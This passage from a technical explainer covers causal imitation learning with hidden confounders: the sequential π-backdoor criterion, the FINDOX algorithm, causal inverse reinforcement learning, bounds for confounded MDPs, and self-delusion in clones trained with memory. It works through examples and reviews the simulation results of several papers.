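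2. Delete every arrow that enters a later action X_{i+1}, …, X_n.
3. Draw new arrows into each later action from the variables in its proposed set, so from Z_{i+1} to X_{i+1} and so on up to X_n.

Actions before X_i keep their original arrows, because the expert still chooses them at this stage. The proposed sets satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion if at least one of the following holds for every action X_i:

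- Z_i d-separates X_i from Y in G′_i without the arrows leaving X_i.
- X_i is not an ancestor of Y in G′_i, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from X_i to Y.

An action therefore passes if its inputs block every non-causal path to the reward, or if it no longer affects the reward. If every action passes, the policies π_i(x_i | z_i) = P(x_i | z_i) together match the expert's reward distribution (Theorem 2.1).

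In the proof, the learner takes over one action at a time, starting with the last. No actions follow X_n, so G′_n is G, and the test for X_n is the single-decision test, except that X_n also passes if it has no effect. If X_n passes, the learner can take it over without changing P(y). The resulting system has the diagram G′_{n−1}, where the same argument applies to X_{n−1}, and so on back to X₁. Changing an action does not alter anything before it, so the recordings still provide the correct P(x_i | z_i) for the earlier actions.

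In the mood example, X₂ passes with {X₁} as its input. The diagram G′₁ then has an arrow from X₁ to X₂ but none from the mood to X₂, so X₁ passes with no inputs. In the counterexample, X₂ can pass only if Z is among its inputs. X₁ then has an open path to Y that it cannot block, and it also affects Y directly, so X₁ fails both conditions.

### When a later action makes an earlier mistake harmless

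Imitation can still succeed when the learner is bound to get an action wrong, if later actions keep that action from affecting the reward. Kumor and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram that contains the chain X₁ → W → X₂ → Y, an arrow Z → Y, and a hidden common cause U₁ of X₁ and Z.

For example, a driver approaches a fork where one of the two branches is closed. The driver has heard on the radio which branch will be open (U₁) and picks a lane (X₁). The car then travels in a lane (W) and takes a branch (X₂), which for this driver is always determined by the lane. The branch that is actually open (Z) becomes visible shortly before the fork. The reward Y is 1 if the car takes the open branch. The learner has no radio, so it does not observe U₁.

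The learner therefore has to guess which lane to take, and it is wrong half the time. If it then copies the driver's rule for the second action, which is to follow the lane, it repeats the mistake at the fork and scores 0.5 on average. If it copies P(x₂ | z) instead, it takes the open branch every time and scores 1, even though the driver never used the view of the fork. In the diagram G′₁, the arrow into X₂ comes from Z rather than W, so no chain of arrows leads from X₁ to the reward.

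A learner that used both W and Z could fail again. The lane and the open branch always agree in the recordings, so the data don't show what to do when they differ. Once the learner is guessing, they differ half the time. Using W also restores the chain from X₁ to Y, which is why the criterion rules it out.

Shielding depends on when information arrives and how W is related to the reward. If the open branch became visible only after X₂, the expert's performance would not be imitable. Kumor and colleagues show that imitation also fails if W and Y have a hidden common cause. In their construction, U₂ consists of two hidden random bits. The first action selects one of them, which then appears as W, and the last action must equal the bit that Z selects. The expert knows from U₁ which bit Z will select, but the learner has to guess. A learner that guesses right can read the required bit from W,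 but one that guesses wrong sees the other bit and has only a 50% chance of choosing the last action correctly. The learner therefore succeeds at most 75% of the time.

### An algorithm for finding the inputs

The fork example also shows why the engineer can't choose the input sets independently. Considered alone, X₂ could use W, X₁, Z or any combination of them, but X₁ passes only if X₂ uses Z alone. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and so does the number of combinations across actions. Kumor and colleagues avoid searching through all of them with FINDOX, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

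FINDOX builds a set O^X that contains actions the learner can take over, together with variables that will stop affecting the reward once it has done so. It works as follows:

1. It removes all variables that do not affect the reward, directly or indirectly.
2. It goes through the remaining observed variables from the latest to the earliest. If all the direct effects of a variable are already in O^X, later actions can cut that variable off from the reward. FINDOX adds it if the learner can also block its hidden links to variables that may still affect the reward, using only what it will have seen by the time of those later actions.
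3. If an action does not qualify in this way, FINDOX adds it if the learner can block the hidden links using variables seen before the action itself.
4. It repeats the pass until O^X stops growing.

The next step is to find the Markov boundary of O^X, the smallest set of other observed variables that makes O^X independent of all the remaining ones. The formula is

Pa⁺(C(Ch⁺(O^X))) \ O^X

The formula works from the inside out. Ch⁺ adds the direct effects of the variables in O^X, C adds all observed variables connected to these by hidden common causes, and Pa⁺ adds the direct causes of everything collected so far. Here "direct" includes routes that pass only through unobserved variables. The last part removes O^X. For imitation, the algorithm applies the formula to the diagram of causes of Y with the arrows leaving the actions in O^X removed.

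For the fork, with the time order X₁, Z, W, X₂, Y, the run looks like this:

| Variable | What FINDOX does | O^X afterwards | Markov boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ | Adds it, because W blocks its links to the other variables | X₂ | W |
| W | Adds it, because its only effect, X₂, is in the set | W, X₂ | X₁ |
| Z | Skips it, because it affects Y directly and is not an action | W, X₂ | X₁ |
| X₁ | Adds it, because its only effect, W, is in the set and the learner sees Z before X₂ | X₁, W, X₂ | Z |

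Each addition moves the boundary, until the learner relies only on a variable that its own mistakes cannot affect.

Some actions in O^X still influence the reward once all later actions have been taken. These boundary actions have at least one direct effect outside O^X. At the fork, X₂ is a boundary action and X₁ is not. The inputs for each action are the earlier members of the Markov boundary and the earlier boundary actions. This gives X₁ no inputs and X₂ the input set {Z}. Tagor and colleagues simplify the rule by giving inputs only to boundary actions, since the other actions have no effect on the reward.

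Kumor and colleagues prove that sets satisfying the criterion exist if and only if O^X contains every action the learner is meant to take (Theorem 3.1), and that the expert's performance is not imitable if no such sets exist (Theorem 4.1). The criterion is therefore complete, meaning that it is satisfied by exactly those diagrams for which imitation is possible. For any action missing from O^X, the proof constructs an SCM in which the reward depends on a hidden variable that the expert's action reflects and the learner's does not, as in the exclusive-or counterexample.

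Even when the answer is negative, FINDOX finds the largest set of actions that the learner can safely take over. For the counterexample, it returns only X₂. The technical report version of *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* concludes that the expert must keep control of X₁, while the learner can take over X₂. This agrees with the equations, under which a learner that sets X₂ = Z after the expert's own first action scores 1.

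The method runs in polynomial time but is still impractical for very long tasks. In a task with a thousand or more steps, Tagor and colleagues note, the diagram has thousands of variables and the input sets grow in proportion to the number of steps already taken. They consider exact computation infeasible at that scale, so they approximate the sets with a fixed window of recent steps.

### How much the choice of inputs mattered in simulations

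Kumor and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a clone's inputs. One gave it everything observed before the action, which they describe as the most common approach, and another gave it only those direct causes of the expert's action that it could observe. A third applied the single-decision criterion to each action separately, and the last applied the sequential criterion. For each of four diagrams they drew 10,000 random models with discrete variables, trained clones under each rule, and measured the gap between the average rewards of expert and clone:

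| Diagram | Order | Sequential criterion | Each action separately | Observed causes | Everything observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z is a misleading input | Z, X₁, X₂ | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Z and X₁ share a hidden cause | Z, X₁, X₂ | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| Z and X₁ share a hidden cause | X₁, Z, X₂ | 0.04% | Not imitable | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| The exclusive-or counterexample | X₁, Z, X₂ | Not imitable | Not imitable | 0.19% | 0.19% |

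Gaps of 0.04% or 0.05% are sampling error. Using everything fails in the first diagram and using only the expert's observed causes fails in the second, so neither simple rule is safe. The second and third rows have the same diagram, but in the third the learner sees Z too late to use it for X₁. The separate tests then wrongly rule out imitation, while the sequential criterion yields a policy for X₂ that makes up for X₁, as at the fork.

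However, even the worst rule loses only about 0.25% on average, compared with half the reward in the constructed counterexample. Its reported variation, ±0.40%, is larger than its average error, which suggests that the error is very small in most random models and much larger in a few. Naive cloning also had a small average error in the random single-decision models.

In another simulation, Kumor and colleagues built an adversarial causal model around vehicle data from highD, the drone dataset used in the earlier single-decision tests, and trained a neural network for each action. The problem had no solution that treated the actions separately. Clones whose inputs were chosen by the sequential criterion came close to the expert's reward, while those trained under the two simple rules did not. As in the earlier tests, the size of the gap is not an estimate of the usual loss.

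### What the engineer has to supply

The method needs a complete causal diagram, including the hidden common causes. Kumor and colleagues call this a fundamental requirement, because observations alone provably cannot establish the effects of actions. As with the tail light, a single arrow can determine whether the learner can be sure of matching the expert. In the diagram for the fork, the lane is assumed to affect the reward only through the branch taken. If driving in the wrong lane were itself dangerous, there would be an arrow from W to Y, the second action could no longer shield the reward, and the learner could not be sure of matching the driver.

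The engineer also needs to know the order in which the learner receives its information, which may differ from the order in the recordings. The learner cannot base an action on a variable it receives later, however well that variable predicts what the expert did. For example, if an image takes a second to process, a log may list it before an action that the learner would have to take without it. If the engineer used the log's order, FINDOX would accept a policy that the learner cannot run.

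Finally, the learner needs enough data to estimate P(x_i | z_i) for every action. The theorems assume that it knows these distributions exactly, which becomes less realistic as the input sets and the number of actions grow. Tagor and colleagues found that cloning with causally chosen inputs achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized ant maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, but only 71% in a larger maze that takes about 700. They attribute the decline to small prediction errors that accumulate until the ant reaches places the expert never visited.

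FINDOX uses only the diagram and none of this data, so it can return an answer before anyone has collected a large dataset. But it may also reject a task for which one could have found a matching policy using the observed distribution, as in the front-door example with a single action. Kumor and colleagues accept this limitation because methods that use the data often require density estimation, which can take a lot of computation.

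## Guessing the expert's reward under a causal diagram

A learner that copies an expert can do no better than the expert. If a driver regularly brakes too late, a learner that reproduces P(x | z) from well-chosen inputs will brake too late just as often. In *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aim for a policy that on average does at least as well as the expert, and does better if the engineer knows something about the reward. IRL can already achieve this when the expert and learner see the same things, and their paper extends it to learners that see less.

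### A game between the learner and nature

The learner has a causal diagram, the observed distribution P(o) and perhaps some knowledge about the form of the reward. Many SCMs fit all of this. Ruan and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a policy as a zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy π, and an imaginary opponent, which game theorists call nature, picks the compatible SCM M in which the expert's advantage over π is largest. The learner tries to make this worst-case advantage as small as possible:

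ν\* = min_π max_M ( E_M[Y] − E_M[Y | do(π)] )

The inner maximum corresponds to IRL's search for a reward, and the outer minimum to its search for the best policy. If ν\* is zero, the learner does at least as well as the expert in every SCM that fits, and if ν\* is negative, it does better in every one. If ν\* is positive, the expert might do better than the learner.

Because the game compares only average rewards, it gives up the protection against very bad drives that exact matching provides.

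### Beating an expert who acts at random

In the first example, nothing relevant is hidden. X is whether a driver accelerates, Z describes the surrounding traffic and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is Y = X ⊕ Z. The driver ignores the traffic and chooses X by tossing a coin, so the average reward is 0.5. A clone of the driver would also average 0.5.

The learner does not know the reward, but it knows that the reward has the form

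f(x, z) = αx + βz − γxz, with 0 < α < γ

The true reward belongs to this family, since x ⊕ z = x + z − 2xz. When Z = 0, the formula reduces to αx, and accelerating is better because α is positive. When Z = 1, it becomes β + (α − γ)x, and not accelerating is better because α is less than γ. The policy X = ¬Z is therefore best for every reward in the family, and the learner doesn't need to identify the true reward.

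The size of the improvement follows from averaging over the equally likely cases:

Expert: [0 + α + β + (α + β − γ)] / 4 = (α + β)/2 − γ/4

Learner: (α + β)/2

The learner wins by γ/4, which is positive for every member of the family. In the true model γ is 2, so the learner wins by 0.5 and scores 1.

The recordings contributed almost nothing to this success. The driver's actions were random, so they contain no information about good driving, and the learner could have derived X = ¬Z from the two inequalities alone.

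### When the recorded reward is misleading

Ruan and colleagues then add a car horn, U₁, and the wind, U₂, neither of which the drone records. Both are fair coins, and

Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂

X = U₁

Y = ¬X ⊕ Z ⊕ U₂

This is the model from the necessity proof for the π-backdoor criterion, except that success is now 1 instead of 0. The driver, who hears the horn, always scores 1, and every policy available to the learner scores 0.5. The average reward in the recordings would therefore be 1 for every combination of x and z, which a constant function f(x, z) = α fits exactly. Under a constant reward, all policies are equally good, so ordinary IRL may return any of them.

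Ordinary IRL fails here because it treats E[Y | x, z], the average reward when the expert chose x, as the reward for choosing x. That average is 1, but the reward for choosing x is 0.5. A better optimiser would not help, since there is no better policy to find. All the engineer can get from the diagram is a warning before training starts.

### Why IRL needs fewer inputs than cloning

IRL places a stricter requirement on the inputs than cloning does, because it has to predict how well other policies would do, while a clone only has to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Ruan and colleagues define a policy scope as a list of actions with a set of inputs for each. A scope is admissible if it satisfies the sequential π-backdoor criterion, and minimal if removing any input would make it inadmissible.

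Their Theorem 1 says that for a minimal admissible scope,

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ E[Y | x, z] · ρ_π(x, z)

ρ_π(x, z) = ∏_i P(z_i | earlier x and z) · π_i(x_i | z_i)

Here x stands for all the actions that still affect the reward, and z for all their inputs. The policy's occupancy measure, ρ_π, describes how often each combination of inputs and actions occurs when the learner acts. The learner can compute ρ_π from the recordings, because they show how each input depends on what came before. The unknown reward appears only in the factor E[Y | x, z].

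A diagram with the order Z₁, X₁, Z₂, X₂, Y shows why the scope must be minimal. Both actions and Z₂ affect the reward, and Z₂ also affects X₂. Hidden causes link Z₁ with Z₂, Z₂ with X₂, and Z₁ with Y. The second action needs Z₂ as an input, because otherwise the path X₂ ← Z₂ → Y stays open. The first action needs no inputs, but giving it Z₁ does not make a clone perform worse, so the larger scope is still admissible.

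For IRL, however, Z₁ causes trouble, because the formula would then hold Z₁ and Z₂ fixed together. Both are colliders on the path X₂ ↔ Z₂ ↔ Z₁ ↔ Y, so the path opens. For example, let A, B and C be hidden fair coins, with

Z₁ = A ⊕ B

Z₂ = A ⊕ C

X₂ = Z₂ ⊕ C

and let B also affect the reward. The expert's second action equals A, so X₂ and Z₁ together reveal B in the recordings. The learner's own second action reveals nothing about B. The recorded average reward for given values of Z₁ and X₂ therefore mixes the effect of the action with information about B. According to Ruan and colleagues, the value of a policy that uses Z₁ would not be identifiable even if someone had recorded Y. Without Z₁, the formula works and becomes

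E[Y | do(π)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, z₂] · P(z₂ | x₁) · π₁(x₁) · π₂(x₂ | z₂)

### The canonical equation and two algorithms

Putting the occupancy measure into the game gives what Ruan and colleagues call the canonical equation of causal IRL:

ν\* = min_π max_r Σ r(x, z) · [ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z)]

The expert's occupancy measure ρ(x, z) is P(x, z), and r ranges over the rewards that the engineer considers possible. The learner no longer has to search through SCMs. Its problem is now of the same kind as ordinary IRL, so existing algorithms can solve it.

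One of these is MWAL, which Syed and Schapire published in 2008. It assumes that the reward is a weighted average of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars, with weights that are never negative. The engineer thus knows which features are desirable but not how much each one matters. Causal MWAL works as follows:

1. It gives all features equal weight.
2. It finds the best policy for the current weights, for example by dynamic programming.
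3. It uses the causal occupancy measure to compute how much of each feature this policy achieves.
4. It moves weight towards the features on which the policy falls short of the expert, and returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns a mixture that picks each of the policies it has found with equal probability.

The other algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It allows any reward function but subtracts a penalty ψ(r) for complexity. The game then reduces to minimising ψ\*(ρ − ρ_π), where ψ\*(a) is the maximum over r of Σ a·r − ψ(r). With the usual penalty, this amounts to training a discriminator D, a neural network that tries to distinguish the expert's inputs and actions from the learner's:

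min_π max_D E[log D(X, Z)] + E_π[log(1 − D(X, Z))]

Training then proceeds as in a GAN, with the policy as the generator. Causal GAIL trains the same way, but the causal diagram determines the inputs and the formula for the occupancy measure.

### A front-door example by hand

The same approach works without a π-backdoor set if the value of every policy in the scope would be identifiable with Y in the data (Theorem 2). An example is the front-door diagram, here with Z as the variable between X and Y. The learner has no inputs, and the two occupancy measures are

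ρ(x, z) = P(x) · P(z | x)

ρ_π(x, z) = P(x) · Σ_x′ P(z | x′) · π(x′)

In the second line, x′ is the learner's action. The expert's action x remains in the formula as a stand-in for the hidden common cause of X and Y.

One of the paper's experiments is small enough to check by hand. Its background factors U, U_X and U_Z equal 1 with probabilities 0.75, 0.7 and 0.25, and

X = U ⊕ U_X

Z = X ⊕ U_Z

Y = U ⊕ Z

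The expert chooses X = 1 in 40% of cases and scores 0.60. Z equals 1 in 25% of cases after X = 0, and in 75% after X = 1. For a learner that always sets X = 0, most terms of the canonical equation cancel, and the expert's advantage is

0.4 · (0.75 − 0.25) · [r(1, 1) − r(1, 0)] = 0.2 · [r(1, 1) − r(1, 0)]

If the engineer knows that the reward decreases with Z, this cannot be positive, so always choosing X = 0 is safe. With the true values, r(1, 1) = 0.4375 and r(1, 0) = 0.5625, the learner scores 0.625 and a clone scores 0.525.

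Without knowing the reward, the learner couldn't even be sure of matching the expert. For any learner policy π, x and z are independent in ρ_π, while the expert's X and Z are correlated. The two measures therefore differ, so whichever policy the learner chooses, some reward function r favours the expert.

### Where the improvement over the expert comes from

Ruan and colleagues compared causal IRL with ordinary cloning, ordinary IRL and cloning from causally chosen inputs. They repeated each experiment 100 times and reported these average rewards:

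| Experiment | Assumed about the reward | Clone | IRL | Causal clone | Causal IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Nothing | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Highway | Monotone | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Backdoor | Monotone | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Backdoor | Linear | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Front-door | Monotone | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
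| Front-door | Linear | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Front-door with images | Linear | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

"Monotone" means that the expected reward only rises or only falls as certain variables increase. The front-door diagrams have no π-backdoor set, so the causal clone there is the same as the ordinary one.

The two highway rows show how much the diagram and the reward knowledge each contribute. Both rows use the same highD traffic data, artificial reward and learner inputs. The diagram raises the score from 0.38 to 0.49, which is within sampling error of the expert's score. The score rises further to 0.62 only when the learner also has the assumption about the reward, which Ruan and colleagues add as a bonus during training.

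This also follows from the canonical equation. If r can be any function, a policy is safe only if its occupancy measure equals the expert's, because otherwise the expert would do better under some reward. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that without knowledge of the reward, causal IRL generally gives the same result as causal cloning. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise attribute the ability to consistently beat the expert to parametric knowledge about the reward.

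The largest gain in the table, from 0.45 to 0.80, is less reliable evidence than it looks. The equations printed for that experiment make the reward depend on the exclusive-or of the two actions, which is not monotone in both. They also imply that the ordinary clone would score at least 0.32, not 0.24, so the paper probably misstates the model. In another experiment, a driving simulation with no fixed end, causal IRL averaged 0.87 against the expert's 0.80, but the reported variation was ±0.33.

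### What happens when the assumption is wrong

As in the drone model, reversing the reward leaves the recordings unchanged, so the learner cannot use them to detect a false assumption about the reward. If the true reward in the first example is ¬(X ⊕ Z), the driver still scores 0.5, but the learner scores 0 because it still chooses X = ¬Z.

The learner's advantage over this expert is γ/4 whatever the values of α and β, so errors in guessing those two values don't stop it from beating the expert as long as γ is positive. If α is larger than γ, the best policy is to always accelerate, and X = ¬Z is a smaller improvement. But if γ is negative, the learner does worse than the expert.

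In the front-door example, if an engineer wrongly believed that the reward increases with Z, the learner would always choose X = 1 and score 0.375, less than both the expert and the clone.

The result of the highway experiment also depends on the direction of the assumption. According to the experiment's equations, the car succeeds 62% of the time if it drives slower than the car in front by at least a set margin, and 38% of the time otherwise. The best possible score is therefore 0.62, and a learner with the opposite assumption would score 0.38. Ruan and colleagues describe their bonus as encouraging higher speeds, which is the wrong direction under these equations, so either the description or the equations must contain an error.

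A causal clone avoids this risk because, if the diagram is correct, it matches the expert whatever the reward is. Causal IRL gives up some of this generality for a possible improvement over the expert, since its worst-case guarantee covers only the rewards that the engineer included. Including more rewards makes the guarantee more likely to cover the true one but reduces the improvement that can be guaranteed. This trade can still be sensible because engineers often know whether an outcome is good or bad, for example that collisions are bad, without knowing how to weigh it against speed or comfort.

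### Bounding what the recordings leave open

Causal IRL in this form needs a diagram under which the learner could compute the value of its policies if it knew the reward function. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider what a learner can do when hidden causes make this impossible. Their approach, partial identification, is to calculate the range of values an unknown quantity could have and prepare for the worst one. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) instead studies when noisy measurements are enough to identify the policy exactly.

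In a Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state s, the current action x and fresh noise. Here the expert also sees part of that noise, such as a slippery patch of road, and the learner does not. Let R̃(s, x) be the average reward when the expert chose x in state s, and R(s, x) the average reward if someone forces that action. With rewards between 0 and 1,

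R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s)

When the expert would have chosen action x anyway, forcing it changes nothing. In the remaining cases, the reward could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, if a driver brakes 70% of the time in some state and gets an average reward of 0.9 when braking, then the average reward under forced braking would be between 0.63 and 0.93. The same reasoning bounds the probability of each next state.

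If hidden causes affect both the rewards and the next states, these bounds are too wide to guarantee success. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, when every combination of states, actions and rewards has positive probability, some compatible process makes every available policy worse than the expert. With a single step, the reason is simple. In the worst case R(s, x) equals its lower bound, so the two scores are

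Expert: Σ P(s) · R̃(s, x) · P(x | s)

Learner: Σ P(s) · R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) · π(x | s)

If the expert knew exactly when each action would earn a reward, an action would have earned nothing whenever the expert avoided it. The learner's sum would then contain the same terms, but multiplied by probabilities that cannot all be 1.

### When the bounds are good enough

Ruan and colleagues then consider two less severe cases. In the first, hidden causes affect the action and the reward, but the recordings identify the probabilities of the next states. The learner solves

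ν\* = min_π max_R̃ Σ R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) · [ρ(s) − π(x | s) · ρ_π(s)]

where ρ(s) and ρ_π(s) count how often the expert and the learner visit each state, with later visits counting less. The algorithm, CAIL-R, is a version of GAIL that multiplies the discriminator's signal for each of the learner's actions by P(x | s). Actions that the expert seldom took therefore earn less credit.

In the second case, the reward is unconfounded, but a hidden variable affects both the action and the next state. An algorithm called CAIL-T assumes the worst transitions within the bounds. If one next state is worth 0.8 and another 0.2, it gives the better state the lowest probability the bounds allow and assigns the rest to the worse one.

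Both algorithms guarantee that the learner does at least as well as the expert if ν\* ≤ 0. This condition is hard to meet for CAIL-R. In a single-step problem, ρ and ρ_π are equal, so the expert's worst-case advantage is positive whenever any reward is positive. The same difficulty arises in longer problems if the engineer cannot rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. The expert would collect all of that reward at every step, while the lower bound includes only part of it for the learner.

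The learner can make up for this if it reaches good states more often than the expert does. One of the paper's test models has a good state and a bad state. In the good state, the expert succeeds half the time, almost always with action 1. In the bad state, both actions succeed less than 1% of the time, but action 0 leads back to the good state in 68% of cases, compared with 58% for the expert's mix of actions. A learner that picks 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one spends about 57% of its time in the good state, compared with the expert's 53%. Its guaranteed long-run average reward is 0.284 per step, compared with the expert's 0.264. The learner can rely on this plan only if it knows which state is good, so this guarantee also depends on knowledge about the reward.

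Ruan and colleagues simulated 1,000 random models in which hidden causes affected both rewards and next states, and the learner fell short of the expert in all of them. In one, CAIL trailed the expert by 1.9 in total reward but did better than cloning and ordinary GAIL. CAIL-R also outperformed both in a driving simulation with a confounded reward. CAIL-T did best in a simulated treatment task based on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, where cloning and ordinary IRL failed to match the doctors. These comparisons suggest that planning for the worst case can help even without a guarantee.

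### Can a learner surpass the expert without knowing the reward's form?

Tagor and colleagues state no assumption about the form of the reward, yet they report that some learners did slightly better than their experts. They developed their methods partly because causal GAIL performs poorly on long tasks. The first, Causal SQIL, assigns a reward of 1 to every step in the expert's recordings and 0 to every step the learner takes, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The second, Causal IQ-Learn, learns a function that scores the long-term value of each action, and the implied reward can be calculated from that function. Both use causally chosen inputs from a window of recent steps.

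In the medium ant maze, Causal SQIL reached the goal in 90.7% of attempts, compared with 87.6% for the expert. In the large maze, Causal IQ-Learn succeeded in 58.9% of attempts and the expert in 55.9%. But in a medium maze with a simulated humanoid robot, the better of the two methods succeeded in 24.7% of attempts and the expert in 33.8%.

The reported standard errors are between 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points, so the difference in the large maze could easily be chance. The difference in the medium maze is a little over twice its standard error. If the improvement is real, practice may explain it, since these learners, unlike a clone, attempted the maze themselves during training. Tagor and colleagues prove that their windowed inputs satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion under certain assumptions, but they do not prove that either method will match or surpass the expert.

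## Inferring what the expert saw from history and interaction

The methods described so far need a causal diagram, and they cannot handle a variable that only the expert sees unless some other input blocks its path to the reward. In many tasks, however, the learner could infer that variable by acting and observing the results. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see on the road. A self-driving car without the forecast has no information about the ice at first, but it can measure how its wheels grip. If its policy takes the whole history of observations and actions as input, it could infer what the drivers knew.

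Most of this research assumes that the hidden information is a context, θ, which stays fixed throughout an episode. The expert sees θ and acts according to π_E(a | s, θ), while the learner sees only the states s and its own actions. This approach doesn't require a causal diagram of the particular task, but a fixed context is itself a strong causal assumption.

### When the learner mistakes its own actions for the expert's

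*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the obvious approach, cloning the expert with a neural network that has a memory, can lead to "self-delusion". In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert knows which is which.

In a noisy version, the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the expert opens the correct box 90% of the time. A sensor then reports whether the choice was correct, and the report is accurate 80% of the time. The learner, which doesn't know where the prize is, picks box 1 at random, and the sensor reports "wrong".

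If the expert had made this pick, the probability of each location would follow from

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where a is the pick and o the report. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 for box 1 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 for box 2, so the prize would be in box 1 with probability 0.09/0.13, or about 0.69. That is the right answer for someone watching the expert, whose choice is better evidence than the sensor. But the learner's own pick was random and contains no information about the prize. It is an intervention, so the factor P(a | θ) has to go:

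P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two values are now 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability of box 1 is 0.2.

Cloning gives the first answer. The past actions in the recordings are all the expert's, so a network that predicts the next action well has to use them as evidence about θ. Once the learner is in control, the past actions in the input are its own, but the network still treats them as evidence about θ. In the example, a clone would pick box 1 again with probability 0.65, compared with 0.26 for a learner that treats its pick as an intervention.

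More feedback makes this worse. Each time the clone picks box 1, it multiplies its odds for that box by 9, and a "wrong" report only divides them by 4. After three picks of box 1, all reported as wrong, its probability for box 1 has risen to 0.92, when the correct value is 0.015. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), a separate paper from their quadcopter work, calls this repetition "latching". On the icy road, a latching car would treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

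Ortega and colleagues also apply the argument to language models, since these receive their own output as input. They open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps claiming that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even after the customer has corrected it. They expect the effect to be small when the user's words make the hidden facts clear and large when the words are ambiguous. The paper contains no experiment with a language model.

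### Why the best experts can be the hardest to copy

Whether a clone recovers depends on whether the expert or the feedback is more reliable. In the two-box example, the clone latches when the expert is more reliable than the sensor. If the sensor were right 95% of the time, a "wrong" report would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 9, so the clone would switch boxes.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar threshold in a game with five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. They varied the expert's error rate and the rate of false feedback, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each combination. A learner that treated its own actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. A learner that treated its own actions as if the expert had chosen them matched the expert for some combinations and failed for others, with a sharp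 boundary between the two. When it failed, it could keep choosing whichever lever it had tried first, which had a one in five chance of being correct.

Vuorio and colleagues studied the same effect and found that cloning fails when the environment is noisier than the expert. They also trained a recurrent network on unlimited recordings from a five-armed bandit. The network closely matched the theoretical policy that treats past actions as evidence, so its poor performance did not come from too little data or inadequate training.

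In that game, which comes from Ortega and colleagues, the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. When a clone pulls an arm and gets nothing, its odds that the arm is the best still double, because the pull multiplies them by 6 and the bad result divides them by 3. In one run that Ortega and colleagues print, the clone pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and only 5 of those 19 pulls paid out. Under the stated probabilities, however, a clone would never pick any arm with a probability above 60%, so such a run should be very rare. The printed runs may come from a slightly different model.

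### Asking the expert during practice

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual teaching, requires an expert who can answer questions during training:

1. The engineer sets up a task with a context that the expert sees and the learner does not.
2. The learner computes a probability for each possible action and draws its own action from them.
3. The expert reveals what it would do at this point. The loss is −log of the probability that the learner gave to that action.
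4. The learner carries out its own action and stores it in memory. It discards the expert's answer.
5. The learner observes the result and returns to step 2 until the episode ends.

The learner chose all the actions in its memory without seeing θ, so they contain no information about θ beyond what it had already observed. The policy with the lowest loss therefore treats them as interventions:

P(a_t | do(a₁, …, a_{t−1}), o₁, …, o_{t−1})

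DAgger, an older algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, works in nearly the same way. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger was designed to deal with covariate shift, which becomes less important as a clone's predictions improve. Ortega and colleagues point out that when a context is hidden, a clone stays biased however good its predictions are, so the expert's labels are still needed.

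Even with these answers, the learner cannot match the expert from the first step, because it has to act before it has learned anything. Zhang and colleagues' standard of imitability rules out most such tasks for this reason. Swamy and colleagues use a more lenient standard, under which the average gap per step,

(1/T) · ( E_expert[Σ r_t] − E_π[Σ r_t] ),

has to go to zero as the episode length T increases. They prove that for a learner trained on its own histories, the limit of this gap is at most ε · H. Here ε is the error that remains in its imitation of the expert after a long time, and H bounds the total cost of recovering from one mistake. If the history eventually reveals the context and mistakes are recoverable, ε can reach zero and the early errors average out.

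For a clone, the bound is the sum of all its errors, including the early ones. Swamy and colleagues use a cliff example to show that early errors can matter even if the error rate goes to zero. Suppose the learner steps off the cliff at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and earns nothing after that. The probability that it is still on the cliff after t steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1), so it almost certainly falls eventually. Nothing is hidden in this example, which is one reason researchers dispute how much of the problem is covariate shift.

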